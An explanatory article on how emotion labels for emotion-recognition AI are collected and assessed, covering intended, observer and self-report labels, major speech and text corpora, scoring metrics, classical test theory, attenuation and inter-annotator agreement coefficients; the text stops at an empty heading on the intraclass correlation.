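# Self-reported emotion labels as measurements: reliability, validity and the testing of emotion-recognition AI

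## How emotion labels are collected

Emotion recognition is the automatic estimation of a person's emotional state from speech, text, facial expression or bodily signals. A typical system takes in a few seconds of audio or a short text and returns the name of an emotion, such as anger, or a number on a scale from unpleasant to pleasant. Researchers build these systems with machine learning. They collect recordings or texts, have people attach an emotion label to each, train a model on part of the collection and test it on the rest. The test score measures how closely the model's output matches the labels.

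In most sciences, the reference values for testing a model would come from an instrument. No instrument measures anger directly, so the reference is a person's judgement, and people disagree with one another, change their answers when asked again, and misremember what they felt. This noise makes models harder to check, because a model can lose marks for naming the right emotion on a wrongly labelled clip and gain marks for picking up the raters' habits. Psychometrics, the study of measurement in psychology, has long worked on this kind of problem, but using its tools requires knowing who supplies the emotion labels and what question each person is answering.

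### Three labels for one recording

IEMOCAP (interactive emotional dyadic motion capture) is a widely used collection of acted conversations from the University of Southern California (Busso, Bulut and colleagues, 2008). In one scene, a woman tells a friend that she is getting married. The two actors received the situation and a target emotion, happiness for both, and improvised the words. They sat about three metres apart while microphones and video cameras recorded them, and one of them wore 53 facial markers for motion capture. The researchers then cut the conversation into turns, in which one person speaks for 4.5 seconds on average. In the turn from second 23 to second 28, the woman says that he proposed and that she said yes, and laughs.

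The scenario supplies an **intended label**, the emotion the speaker was asked to express, which for this scene is happiness. An intended label exists before recording begins, so it takes no extra work to collect. Busso and colleagues still chose not to base the corpus on it, because an actor may fail to convey the target emotion and two viewers may interpret the same performance differently.

The corpus used **observer labels** instead, which come from other people who see, hear or read the expression. Students watched the videos in order and tagged every turn. For the proposal turn, one student chose "excited", another chose "happy" and a third chose both. The corpus assigns a category only when it has more votes than any other. "Excited" and "happy" received two votes each, so the turn has no agreed category, although none of the three students was in much doubt about the woman's mood.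 Two other students rated the same turn on five-point scales, and both gave it the highest score for pleasantness. Across the corpus, 74.6% of turns received an agreed category.

A **self-report label** comes from the person who had the emotion. Six of the ten IEMOCAP actors later labelled their own improvised scenes, using the same tool and categories as the students. In *The expression and perception of emotions*, Busso and Narayanan (2008) treated these ratings as the best available guide to what the speaker meant to convey, because they assumed that people read themselves better than strangers do. They also conceded that people may be unaware of their own inner state. An actress playing a newly engaged woman has not received a real proposal, so her label probably describes the emotion she recognises in her performance more than any joy over a proposal. Self-reports of spontaneous speech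 are easier to interpret because the speaker is not playing a part.

Machine-learning papers have often called any of these labels "ground truth". Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026), in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, object that the intended, heard and felt emotion are different constructs, meaning different things that researchers want to measure but cannot observe directly. In the Italian corpus they studied, the listeners' most common choice matched the emotion the actor was told to express in 79.1% of clips. In the rest, a model could be right by one label and wrong by the other. Which label is appropriate depends on the use. An archive of performances may need the intended emotion, and a search tool the one that listeners will hear. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) argue in *What You Feel Is Not What They See* that mental health work needs the felt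 emotion, and that a speaker's own label often differs from the observers' labels.

### Categories and scales

The more familiar way to label an emotion is by category, where the rater picks a word from a list. IEMOCAP's list has anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear, surprise, frustration, excitement and neutral, with "other" for anything else. Busso and colleagues describe the length of the list as a trade-off, because a long list lowers agreement between raters and a short one forces them to describe emotions poorly.

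The alternative is to rate emotion on numerical scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and activation (also called arousal) runs from calm to excited. Many corpora add dominance, from weak to strong. Raters usually see the scales as rows of cartoon figures called self-assessment manikins, so they do not have to interpret emotion words. Scales record intensity, which a single word leaves out. For example, cold anger and hot anger share a category but differ in activation. But valence and activation alone cannot fully replace emotion words, because fear and anger are both unpleasant and agitated.

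Researchers also combine ratings differently for the two vocabularies. With categories, they usually take the most frequent choice, known as the plurality. With scales, they take the average. An average always exists, but it can hide disagreement: five raters who answer 1, 1, 4, 7 and 7 on a seven-point scale have the same mean as five raters who all answer 4. A plurality vote can end in a tie, and how researchers handle tied clips affects the later test. In a 2025 challenge on podcast speech, according to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025), the organisers left clips without an agreed emotion out of the test set. Scores from such a test measure performance on the clips that people found easier to agree about. Giordano and colleagues instead keep the whole distribution of votes, so that three votes for joy and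 two for surprise become 0.6 joy and 0.4 surprise.

### Forms of self-report

People can report their own emotions in several ways, and these differ mainly in how much the answer relies on memory.

A **momentary report** is a rating of what one feels now. In the experience sampling method, a phone or other device prompts participants several times over a day or longer to record their current state. Gao, Ananthan and colleagues (*Critiquing Self-report Practices for Human Mental and Wellbeing Computing at Ubicomp*, 2023) favour this method over long-interval surveys because it relies less on recall and can store the time and place of each answer. In the laboratory, researchers approximate a momentary report by asking for a rating straight after each task.

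A **retrospective report** is a rating of what one felt earlier. Some are made purely from memory, as when a questionnaire asks about the past two weeks. These are easy to collect from many people but open to recall bias. Others are made while watching a recording of oneself, as the IEMOCAP actors did. The recording helps memory, but it also lets speakers see and hear themselves as observers do. El-Tawil and colleagues suspect that this is why self-reports in IEMOCAP are closer to observer labels than self-reports made on the spot in another corpus. However, the two corpora also differ in whether the speakers were acting, which could explain some of the difference.

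Writers sometimes label their own texts. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes EXPRESS, a dataset built from about 33,700 Reddit posts. A program searched for phrases such as "I feel" or "I am" followed by an emotion word, then hid the word and kept it as the label for a language model to guess. The researchers took the emotion words from an existing list of 271, of which 251 appeared in the posts, but the writers had used them unprompted. The dataset misses writers who show an emotion without naming it. For an older dataset, ISEAR, researchers instead named seven emotions and asked participants to describe an occasion when they had felt each one.

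All of these methods share the usual weaknesses of questionnaires. Gao and colleagues list several, including answering in a way that looks good to others, avoiding the ends of the scale, letting one's current mood affect the answer, and guessing when the question is unclear.

### The main datasets

Five datasets recur in the research on label quality.

**IEMOCAP** contains about twelve hours of conversation between ten actors, seven professionals and three drama students, in 10,039 turns. About half the turns come from scripted plays and half from improvised scenes. Three students assigned emotion categories to each turn, and two rated it on the scales. Only the improvised scenes have self-reports, and El-Tawil and colleagues found usable ones for 2,411 segments.

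**MuSE** (Multimodal Stressed Emotion) is smaller and not acted. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues, 2019) describes recordings of 28 University of Michigan students, made once during final exams and again afterwards. The students answered personal questions aloud, such as what they felt most grateful for, and rated their own activation and valence after each answer. The researchers divided the answers into utterances of about twelve seconds and paid eight online workers to rate each one. One set of workers received the clips in random order and another in the order they were spoken, so the corpus has two sets of observer labels. The self-reports are coarser because one rating covers a whole answer of about two minutes, or roughly ten utterances, during which the speaker's feelings may well have changed.

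*The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) presents MSP-Podcast, the largest of the speech emotion corpora it compares, with 409 hours of speech from more than 3,600 speakers. The team cut podcasts into clips of 2.75 to 11 seconds, because shorter clips give listeners too little to judge the emotion by and the emotion may shift in longer ones. Because most talk is neutral, they used existing emotion recognition models to pick out clips likely to be emotional. At least five people then labelled each clip by emotion category and rated its valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 7.

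A large corpus needs extensive quality control. Around September 2021 the team collecting these ratings noticed that workers on their crowdsourcing platform were taking jobs as soon as they appeared, and that some batches came back with every clip marked "happy", which suggested bots. They removed 430 workers along with 44,968 annotations and moved the work to student raters, who had to pass a screening test and received a weekly report on how well they agreed with their colleagues. Students whose agreement fell too low received extra training, in which they re-rated clips and then saw what the others had chosen. This kind of training makes raters more consistent, but it may do so partly by teaching them the group's conventions, which can be wrong about how an emotion such as anger sounds.

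**GoEmotions** (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset of 58,000 English Reddit comments with labels from a list of 27 emotions plus neutral. Its 82 raters could give a comment more than one emotion. Three raters read each comment, and two more joined if no two of them agreed on any emotion (*SHALA-LLM*, 2026).

Giordano and colleagues used Emozionalmente, an Italian corpus of 6,902 clips in which 431 amateur actors spoke set sentences to express anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutrality. A separate group of 829 listeners then supplied five judgements for each clip.

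| Dataset | Material | Intended label | Self-report label | Observer label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | Acted conversations, English | Yes, one per actor in each improvised scene | Yes, for some improvised scenes, after watching the video | Yes |
| MuSE | Spoken answers to personal questions, English | No | Yes, after each answer | Yes |
| MSP-Podcast | Podcast speech, English | No | No | Yes |
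| GoEmotions | Reddit comments, English | No | No | Yes |
| Emozionalmente | Acted sentences, Italian | Yes | No | Yes |

The two largest collections here hold only observer labels, which is normal. El-Tawil and colleagues know of no audio datasets besides IEMOCAP and MuSE that contain self-reports on the valence and activation scales. Of the fifteen text datasets Shu and colleagues compare, only ISEAR and their own EXPRESS have labels from the person who felt the emotion. The reason is largely practical, since a research team can pay strangers to listen to thousands of podcast clips but cannot easily find the speakers and ask what they were feeling in a particular five seconds. As a result, most emotion recognition models learn what an expression sounds or looks like to others, whatever their makers call the output.

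### Reliability and validity

A procedure is reliable if it gives much the same result when repeated under the same conditions. A measurement is valid to the degree that evidence supports interpreting it as a measure of the intended construct.

A bathroom scale illustrates reliability and validity. If someone steps on it three times in a minute and it shows 68, 74 and 70 kilograms, it is unreliable, and the average of many readings would be more trustworthy than any single one. If it shows 73 every time for a person who weighs 70, it is reliable but wrong, and more readings will not help. If the scale is accurate but its owner treats weight as a measure of physical fitness, the interpretation is wrong, since weight and fitness are different things.

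Emotion labels can go wrong in three ways. A tired rater who scores the same clip 3 on one occasion and 5 on the next adds random error, which averaging over several raters reduces. Raters who all hear a loud voice as angry share a systematic error, which adding more raters with the same habit does not remove. Even ratings that accurately capture how a clip sounds do not directly measure what the speaker felt. Classical test theory defines reliability as the share of the variation in ratings that is not due to random error.

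Researchers check reliability by comparing different raters on the same item, by asking the same person twice, or by comparing several questions that should have similar answers. Validity has no such routine check, so researchers have to judge it from other evidence about what the labels are meant to measure. For felt emotion, all of that evidence is indirect.

### How researchers score a model

For ratings on a scale, the simplest score is the **Pearson correlation**, written r. It measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. If x stands for the model's outputs and y for the labels,

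r = cov(x, y) / (sd(x) × sd(y))

where sd is the standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean, and cov is the covariance, the average product of the two sets' deviations from their own means. Pearson correlation ignores any constant shift or stretch. Suppose the labels for five clips are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a model outputs 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Every output is wrong by one point, yet r is exactly 1.

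The **concordance correlation coefficient**, or CCC, closes that gap by penalising differences in mean and spread:

CCC = 2 × cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

Here var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. CCC falls to 0.8 for the model that is always one point too high. It also falls to 0.8 for a model that gets the mean right but squeezes its outputs into half the range (3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5). CCC reaches 1 only when every output equals its label.

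A common score for emotion categories is **F1**, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For anger, precision is the share of the clips the model classifies as angry that are labelled "angry", and recall is the share of the clips labelled "angry" that the model classifies as angry. If 20 clips are labelled "angry" and the model classifies 30 clips as angry, 15 of them correctly, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.6. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the emotions, so a rare emotion like fear counts as much as neutral speech.

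None of these scores separates the model's mistakes from the raters'. When Demszky and colleagues trained a language model on GoEmotions, it reached an average F1 of 0.46, which they described as "leaving much room for improvement". That description assumes a model could score 1. If a second set of equally careful raters would have labelled many comments differently, even a model that predicted exactly how readers on average perceive each comment would score below 1, and part of the gap would come from the labels.

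## What classical test theory says about a noisy rating

To judge how far noisy labels distort a test score, researchers need to know how large the raters' errors are, but they cannot observe those errors directly. Classical test theory offers a way to estimate them from repeated ratings alone. Charles Spearman published the core of the theory in 1904. Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, credits that paper with splitting an observed score into a true part and an error part, and with using parallel tests to measure reliability. In a second paper that year, Spearman examined why laboratory tests of simple mental skills barely correlated with ratings of intelligence, and concluded that poor measurement was much of the reason.

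### True scores and errors

The theory splits every numerical rating X into a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average a researcher would get by repeating the same measurement infinitely many times under the same conditions. This is a thought experiment, since reporting a feeling over and over would change the feeling. For observer labels, different raters can supply the repeated measurements. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, applies the model this way to essay marks. The true score, T, is the average mark an essay would get from the whole population of raters, and the error, E, is one rater's deviation from that average.

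Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II: On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness of Cronbach's Alpha*, stress that a true score belongs to one person, one specific test and one set of conditions. It is therefore not the same as the truth about a feeling. If a researcher rewords the question or replaces a seven-point scale with a five-point one, the true score may change even though the feeling has not.

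Classical test theory assumes that rating errors average zero, that they are unrelated to the true scores, and that the error in one rating is unrelated to the error in any other. Under the second assumption, knowing that a clip has a high true score doesn't help predict whether its next rating will be too high or too low.

The first two assumptions follow almost automatically from the definition of the true score as an average. If someone's mood is as pleasant as a seven-point scale allows, their ratings can be too low but never too high, so they average perhaps 6.8. The theory sets the true score at 6.8, not 7, and the errors still average zero. *Bias and precision in true-score estimation* (2026) points out that the size of the errors can also differ from person to person. The third assumption is a claim about how people behave, and it can be false.

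The model needs numbers, so it suits ratings of valence or activation. For emotion categories, researchers usually report chance-corrected agreement coefficients instead.

### Reliability as a share of variance

Because errors and true scores are unrelated, their variances add up:

var(X) = var(T) + var(E)

Reliability is the share of the total that comes from true scores:

reliability = var(T) / var(X)

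Suppose the true valence scores of a set of clips have a variance of 1, and the errors of a single rating also have a variance of 1. The ratings then have a variance of 2 and a reliability of 0.50, meaning that half of their variance comes from differences between clips and half from error.

The formula looks useless at first, because T is invisible. Spearman's way round this was to take two parallel ratings, meaning two ratings that share the same true scores and have errors of the same size. Call them X1 and X2. Their covariance has four parts:

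cov(X1, X2) = cov(T + E1, T + E2) = var(T) + cov(T, E2) + cov(E1, T) + cov(E1, E2)

The assumptions set the last three parts to zero, which leaves var(T). Parallel ratings have the same standard deviation, so turning this covariance into a correlation means dividing it by var(X):

corr(X1, X2) = var(T) / var(X) = reliability

The correlation between two parallel ratings is something anyone can calculate, and it equals the ratio that nobody could observe.

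Reliability also depends on what people are rating. If the same careful raters move from a varied set of clips to mostly neutral talk, the variance of the true scores might fall from 1 to 0.25. With the error variance unchanged at 1, reliability drops from 0.50 to 0.20. A reliability figure from one corpus may therefore be a poor guide to reliability in another, even with the same raters and the same scale.

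### Why the square root sets the limit

How closely does a noisy rating follow its own true score? The covariance of X with T is var(T), since the error contributes nothing. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

corr(X, T) = var(T) / (sd(X) × sd(T)) = sd(T) / sd(X) = √reliability

Groh (2025), in *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability*, calls the correlation between the observed score and the true score the reliability index. Reliability is the square of this correlation (De la Torre, Sijtsma and Kreitchmann, 2026, *Revisiting reliability and measurement precision*).

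A rating with a reliability of 0.50 correlates with the true score at √0.50, or about 0.71. Two such raters correlate with each other at only 0.50 because both ratings contain noise, while the true score contains none. A less noisy measure of the same true score can therefore correlate with either rater above 0.50.

The rating's correlation with any other measure, such as another questionnaire, heart rate or a model's output, cannot exceed 0.71 either, as long as the two measures' errors are unrelated. If tired participants misread the scale and answer two questions in the same wrong way, the two answers can correlate above 0.71 because they share an error.

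### Attenuation

Random error weakens the observed relationship between two measures, an effect known as **attenuation**. Let X be a self-report of valence and Y some other measure, each with its own true score and its own error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to both true scores, they drop out of the covariance:

cov(X, Y) = cov(T_X, T_Y)

They do not drop out of the standard deviations, because noise spreads the ratings out. Since reliability is var(T) / var(X), the standard deviation of X equals that of its true scores divided by √rel(X), where rel(X) is the reliability of X. The same goes for Y. Putting these into the formula for a correlation gives Spearman's result:

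corr(X, Y) = corr(T_X, T_Y) × √(rel(X) × rel(Y))

Suppose the true correlation is 0.60, the self-report has a reliability of 0.50 and the other measure has no error. The observed correlation will be 0.60 × √0.50, or about 0.42. If the other measure also has a reliability of 0.50, the observed correlation will be 0.30. A researcher who saw 0.30 might well conclude that the two things were only weakly related.

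Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, show how much realistic noise can lower an observed correlation. They study laboratory tasks that measure how well people ignore distracting information. Scores on two popular tasks of this kind rarely correlate above about 0.2, which could mean that the tasks involve different abilities or only that each is noisy. They simulated 200 people with a true correlation of 0.78 and a typical amount of noise, and observed a correlation of 0.33.

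They also explain that a bigger sample does not remove the downward bias in the observed correlation. Adding participants makes the correlation more precise, but only adding trials for each participant removes the bias, so a large study with few trials gives a precise but badly wrong estimate. In an emotion corpus, clips correspond to participants and ratings per clip to trials. Hundreds of hours of speech with one rating per clip would therefore give a very precise estimate of an attenuated correlation.

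### Correcting for attenuation

Spearman's formula can run backwards. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities gives an estimate of the correlation between the true scores:

corr(T_X, T_Y) = corr(X, Y) / √(rel(X) × rel(Y))

In the example with one noisy measure, 0.42 / 0.71 recovers the original 0.60, apart from rounding.

With real data, the corrected correlation can come out above 1, which is impossible for a correlation, because the formula holds for exact values and researchers have only estimates from samples. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.45 and the estimated reliabilities are 0.35 and 0.50. The corrected value is 0.45 / 0.42, or about 1.08. One of the reliabilities probably came out too low by chance, and dividing by a small number magnifies the error. When Rouder and colleagues simulated data with a true correlation of 0.80, the corrected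 values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about a tenth of them exceeded 1. A corrected value of 0.45 in the same simulation is just as wrong, but harder to notice because it is a possible correlation.

As a safeguard, *Measured or Real?* (2026) proposes testing whether each reliability differs significantly from zero before making a correction. If either fails the test, the researcher makes no correction. If both pass, the researcher divides by the upper end of each reliability's confidence interval instead of the estimate, which keeps the correction small when the reliabilities are uncertain.

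*Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) shows that Spearman's correction for attenuation applies only when the errors in the two measures are uncorrelated, and that measurement error can otherwise inflate a correlation as well as weaken it. For example, people who rate their anger and their stress within the same minute may rate both too high because they have misunderstood the scale. The two ratings will then correlate more strongly than the feelings do, and correcting for attenuation would inflate the correlation further.

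### The error in a single rating

Reliability describes a whole set of ratings. The **standard error of measurement** turns it into the typical size of one error, in points on the scale:

SEM = sd(X) × √(1 − reliability)

For ratings with a variance of 2, the standard deviation is 1.41, and with a reliability of 0.50 the standard error of measurement (SEM) is 1 point. If the errors are normally distributed, about two thirds of repeated ratings would fall within one point of the true score and about 95% within two points, which is a wide range on a seven-point scale. The difference between two ratings contains both of their errors, so its standard error is larger, about 1.4 points. If someone rates their valence at 4 before an event and at 5 after it, measurement error alone could easily produce the change.

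A single extreme rating also probably overstates the true score. Someone who answers 7 when the average answer is 4 is more likely to have slipped upwards than downwards, because few people have true scores near the top. De la Torre and colleagues give the usual adjustment, which weights the rating by its reliability:

estimated T = reliability × X + (1 − reliability) × mean(X)

With a reliability of 0.50, the 7 becomes an estimate of 5.5. Across all ratings, such estimates have a smaller average error than the raw scores, about 0.7 points instead of 1. They also pull scores towards the mean, including those of the few people who really were that happy.

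### Averaging several ratings

The theory also shows how much averaging reduces random error. If k raters have independent errors of equal size, the mean of their ratings has the same true score as before, but its error variance shrinks to var(E) / k. Writing the new reliability in terms of the old one gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

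reliability of the mean of k ratings = k × rel / (1 + (k − 1) × rel)

Averaging three ratings with a reliability of 0.50 each gives a reliability of 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. This raises the cap on any correlation with the rating from 0.71 for a single rating to 0.87 for the average.

| Ratings averaged | Reliability | Cap on correlations | Observed value of a true 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
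| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.57 |

Going from one rating to three raises the cap by 0.16, but the next five ratings add only about half as much.

In practice, single ratings are often less reliable. In *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026), 921 participants rated how strongly a given property applies to a given word. For words on their own, the reliability of a single rating was 0.40, and that of the mean of eight was 0.84. When the word appeared in a sentence that strengthened its link to the property, the figures were 0.24 and 0.72. Both pairs necessarily match the Spearman–Brown formula, because the two coefficients were calculated from the same variances. By the same formula, raising reliability from 0.24 to 0.90 would take about 29 ratings for each item.

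Researchers also use the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate reliability from a single group of raters. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) used 25 people's ratings of how real a set of AI-generated images looked. They randomly split the raters into groups of 12 and 13, averaged each group's ratings for every image and correlated the two sets of averages, repeating the split 20 times. That correlation estimates the reliability of a panel of about 12 people, so they applied the formula with k = 2 to estimate the reliability of the full panel.

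The formula fails if raters share a systematic error, such as hearing every loud voice as angry. The averaged rating will then look very reliable, because another panel that made the same error would reproduce it.

### When error has several sources

Classical test theory puts everything in a rating except the true score into a single error term, E, and treats it as random. Petersen calls this assumption unrealistic in the textbook chapter *Generalizability Theory*. A rating of an emotional clip can vary with the rater, the day, or the wording of the question. Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced generalizability theory in 1963 to separate these sources of variation. The theory calls each source a facet and estimates how much variance it contributes.

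Suppose the ratings of a set of clips have three sources of variance. Differences between clips that all raters would agree on contribute 1.0. Personal interpretations, such as one rater always hearing a certain speaker as irritable, contribute 0.5. Momentary slips contribute another 0.5. If a researcher asks the same rater twice, the personal interpretations repeat and only the slips differ, so the correlation between the two sets of ratings is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. If the researcher asks two different raters, the interpretations differ too, and the correlation is 1.0 / 2 = 0.50.

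Both reliabilities are correct, but for different purposes. A researcher who wants to know what this particular rater thinks of the clips should use 0.75. One who wants to know how the clips sound to people in general should use 0.50, because the rater's personal interpretation then counts as error.

The choice also determines how best to collect three ratings per clip. Three raters who answer once each give a reliability of 0.75 for how the clips sound to people in general, while one rater who answers three times gives 0.60. More answers from that one rater could never raise the figure above 0.67, because repetition averages out the rater's slips but not their personal interpretations.

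A study can separate only the facets that it varies. If every rater sees the same question, the study can't show how much the wording contributes, and the wording's effect becomes part of the true score. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, raise the same problem with tests of AI models. Benchmark designers typically write each question in a single wording, so any effect of that wording becomes part of the model's apparent ability. They suggest adding a term for wording to the classical equation. Estimating it requires several versions of each question, which emotion corpora rarely have.

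### What changes when people rate their own feelings

Classical test theory fits observer labels fairly well, and much better than it fits self-reports, because a clip stays the same while different people rate it and a researcher can always hire another rater.

The most obvious difficulty in applying classical test theory to emotion ratings is that feelings change. Leertouwer and Schuurman (2025), in *Reliability for single item measures*, explain that the theory was built for traits, such as working memory, that stay stable over the two weeks between tests. For such traits, any change in a person's score counts as measurement error. When enthusiasm is measured three times a day, most of the change may be real, because people feel more enthusiastic reading a good book than standing in a queue.

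The reliability of a rating depends on what the researcher wants to know. Suppose the variance in self-reports has three sources: 0.5 from differences between people's usual moods, 1.0 from real changes over the day and 0.5 from random reporting errors. If the researcher wants to compare people's usual moods, the changes over the day count as noise, and a single rating has a between-person reliability of only 0.5 / 2.0, or 0.25. If the researcher wants to tell one person's good moments from their bad ones, those changes are the signal, and the within-person reliability is 1.0 / 1.5, or 0.67. A label for a few seconds of speech is meant to capture a momentary state, so a published figure for how well a questionnaire separates people is little evidence of the label's quality.

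Changing feelings also spoil the obvious way of measuring reliability, which is to ask again later. Groh shows that the correlation between the two answers is then a product:

retest correlation = stability × reliability

Here stability is the correlation between the true scores on the two occasions. A question with a reliability of 0.90, about a feeling with a stability of 0.80, gives a retest correlation of 0.72. A much noisier question, with a reliability of 0.72, gives the same correlation if the feeling has not changed. The retest correlation alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

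Asking again straight away leaves less time for the feeling to change but creates another problem, because people remember what they said. Leertouwer and Schuurman describe someone who rates their enthusiasm on a scale from 0 to 100 and would have accepted any number up to 20. If they pick one almost at random, remember it and enter it again, the second answer repeats the first error exactly. This violates the assumption that errors are unrelated. Groh's formula for this case adds a term for repeated error:

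retest correlation = stability × reliability + error correlation × (1 − reliability)

If ratings have a reliability of 0.50, true scores have a stability of 0.80 and errors correlate at 0.60 across occasions, the test-retest correlation is 0.70. Psychologists conventionally call that acceptable, even though half the variance in the ratings is error.

A statistical model can separate change from error without asking the question again soon after. Leertouwer and Schuurman describe one for long series of ratings, which assumes that a real feeling carries over to the next rating and a slip of the finger does not. The model therefore counts brief feelings as error. If someone eats a biscuit at three o'clock and cheers up for ten minutes, the effect has gone by the evening rating. This makes the model's estimate of reliability a lower bound, and emotions that last for seconds would lower it most.

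Self-reports are also harder to average than listeners' ratings, because only the person who had the feeling can supply one. A researcher can hire more listeners to average out their individual quirks. Asking the same person several questions about anger allows some averaging of self-reports, but emotion corpora usually ask only one question per scale.

This makes people's rating habits hard to detect. One speaker may never go above 5 on a seven-point scale, while another marks 7 for any pleasant moment. These habits recur in every answer, so by definition they belong to the true score. Suppose that in a group of speakers, real differences in feeling contribute a variance of 1.0, habits contribute 0.5 and slips contribute 0.5. Asking everyone twice gives a reliability of 0.75, which implies that a single rating correlates at 0.87 with the true score, habits included. Its correlation with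 the feeling itself is 1 / √2, or 0.71, and averaging endless repeated ratings would raise that only to 0.82.

Rating habits do less harm when we compare one person's ratings with each other. If someone rates everything a point too high, the differences between their ratings are unaffected, and subtracting each speaker's average rating removes the error. But it also removes any real difference in how happy the speakers usually are. And it doesn't help with a speaker who keeps every answer near the middle of the scale, whose moods will still seem flatter than they are.

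### High reliability without validity

Reliability limits validity. A rating that correlates at no more than 0.71 with anything independent of its errors cannot correlate at 0.90 with the feeling it is supposed to measure. Textbooks and papers, such as *How much habituation is enough?* (2026), therefore describe reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

The calculations above don't depend on what the rating measures. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, point out that classical theory does not require the questions in a test to measure the same thing. Suppose a researcher adds each person's shoe size, scaled to have the same variance as the true anger scores, to an anger rating with a reliability of 0.50. Shoe size hardly changes, so the reliability of the total rises to 0.67. But if anger and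 shoe size are unrelated, the total is a less valid measure of anger than the rating alone, because its correlation with true anger falls from 0.71 to 0.58.

Raters can bring something irrelevant into their ratings without anyone noticing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reports that two panels of people rated the same summaries, and the average ratings of both panels were reliable (0.79 and 0.83). Yet an AI system that graded the summaries looked strongly validated against one panel and uncorrelated with the other.

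Correcting for attenuation would not have exposed the problem, because both panels were reliable. The study covers a single dataset and could not show why the panels differed or which was right, though the likely causes of the difference all lie in how the researchers who collected the ratings commissioned them. Hiring more raters for either panel would have made its average more reliable but would not have changed the disagreement between the two panels' true scores.

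## Agreement between annotators in emotion datasets

Researchers have several annotators label the same items, count how often the labels match, and correct for matches expected by chance. They do this because a label such as "anger" is not a number and cannot be split into a true score and an error. They usually report the result in the paper that introduces the dataset, often as the main evidence that the labels are good.

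### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators choose the same label. It looks impressive whenever one label is common. If two students mark 90% of clips "neutral" and 10% "angry" at random, without listening, they still match on 82% of the clips. **Cohen's kappa**, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, removes this advantage:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, as it would be for the two students.

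Now suppose two raters do listen. Each recognises 90% of the angry clips and wrongly hears anger in 10% of the others, and their mistakes are independent. They label one set of 1,000 clips in which half the speakers are angry, and another in which a tenth are.

| | Half the clips angry | A tenth of the clips angry |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters choose "angry" | 410 | 90 |
| Only the first rater chooses "angry" | 90 | 90 |
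| Only the second rater chooses "angry" | 90 | 90 |
| Both choose "not angry" | 410 | 730 |
| Raw agreement | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.39 |

The raters are equally skilled and agree equally often in both sets, but kappa falls from 0.64 to 0.39. In the second set both raters mostly answer "not angry", so chance alone would produce 70% agreement. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) describes it as one of the strongest criticisms of kappa and mentions a proposal to abandon the coefficient.

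The lower figure is still a useful warning. Of the clips that either rater marks "angry", a tenth are false alarms in the balanced set and half are in the other set. Anyone collecting angry clips from everyday speech, where anger is rare, will get worse labels from the same raters. In classical test theory, the reliability of ratings on a scale also drops when the clips differ less. When there are two categories and both raters use them in the same proportions, kappa equals the Pearson correlation between the raters, which is the reliability of a single rating.

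Researchers sometimes blame the paradox when kappa is rightly low. *UrduSpeech* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.141 for five-point ratings of an Urdu speech corpus, but also reports that 87.67% of ratings agreed to within one point. Because 92.78% of the ratings were 4s or 5s, two ratings drawn at random would both be 4 or 5, and so within one point of each other, about 86% of the time. The raters therefore agreed barely more often than chance would predict.

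### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa in its original form covers two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends it to more raters and uses the same formula, with agreement averaged over all pairs. **Krippendorff's alpha** counts disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between two labels for the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between two labels drawn from anywhere in the dataset. For categories, the disagreement is 0 if the two labels match and 1 if they differ. For a scale, researchers usually square the difference, so ratings of 2 and 3 disagree by 1 and ratings of 2 and 6 disagree by 16. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels, so it suits crowdsourcing, where each worker labels only a few clips.

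Many researchers interpret these coefficients with a table that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Journals have often expected at least 0.6. Wong and colleagues consider such fixed thresholds unreasonable for crowdsourced judgements on subjective topics. The thresholds became customary when two graduate students, following detailed guidelines, typically labelled a balanced collection.

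### The intraclass correlation

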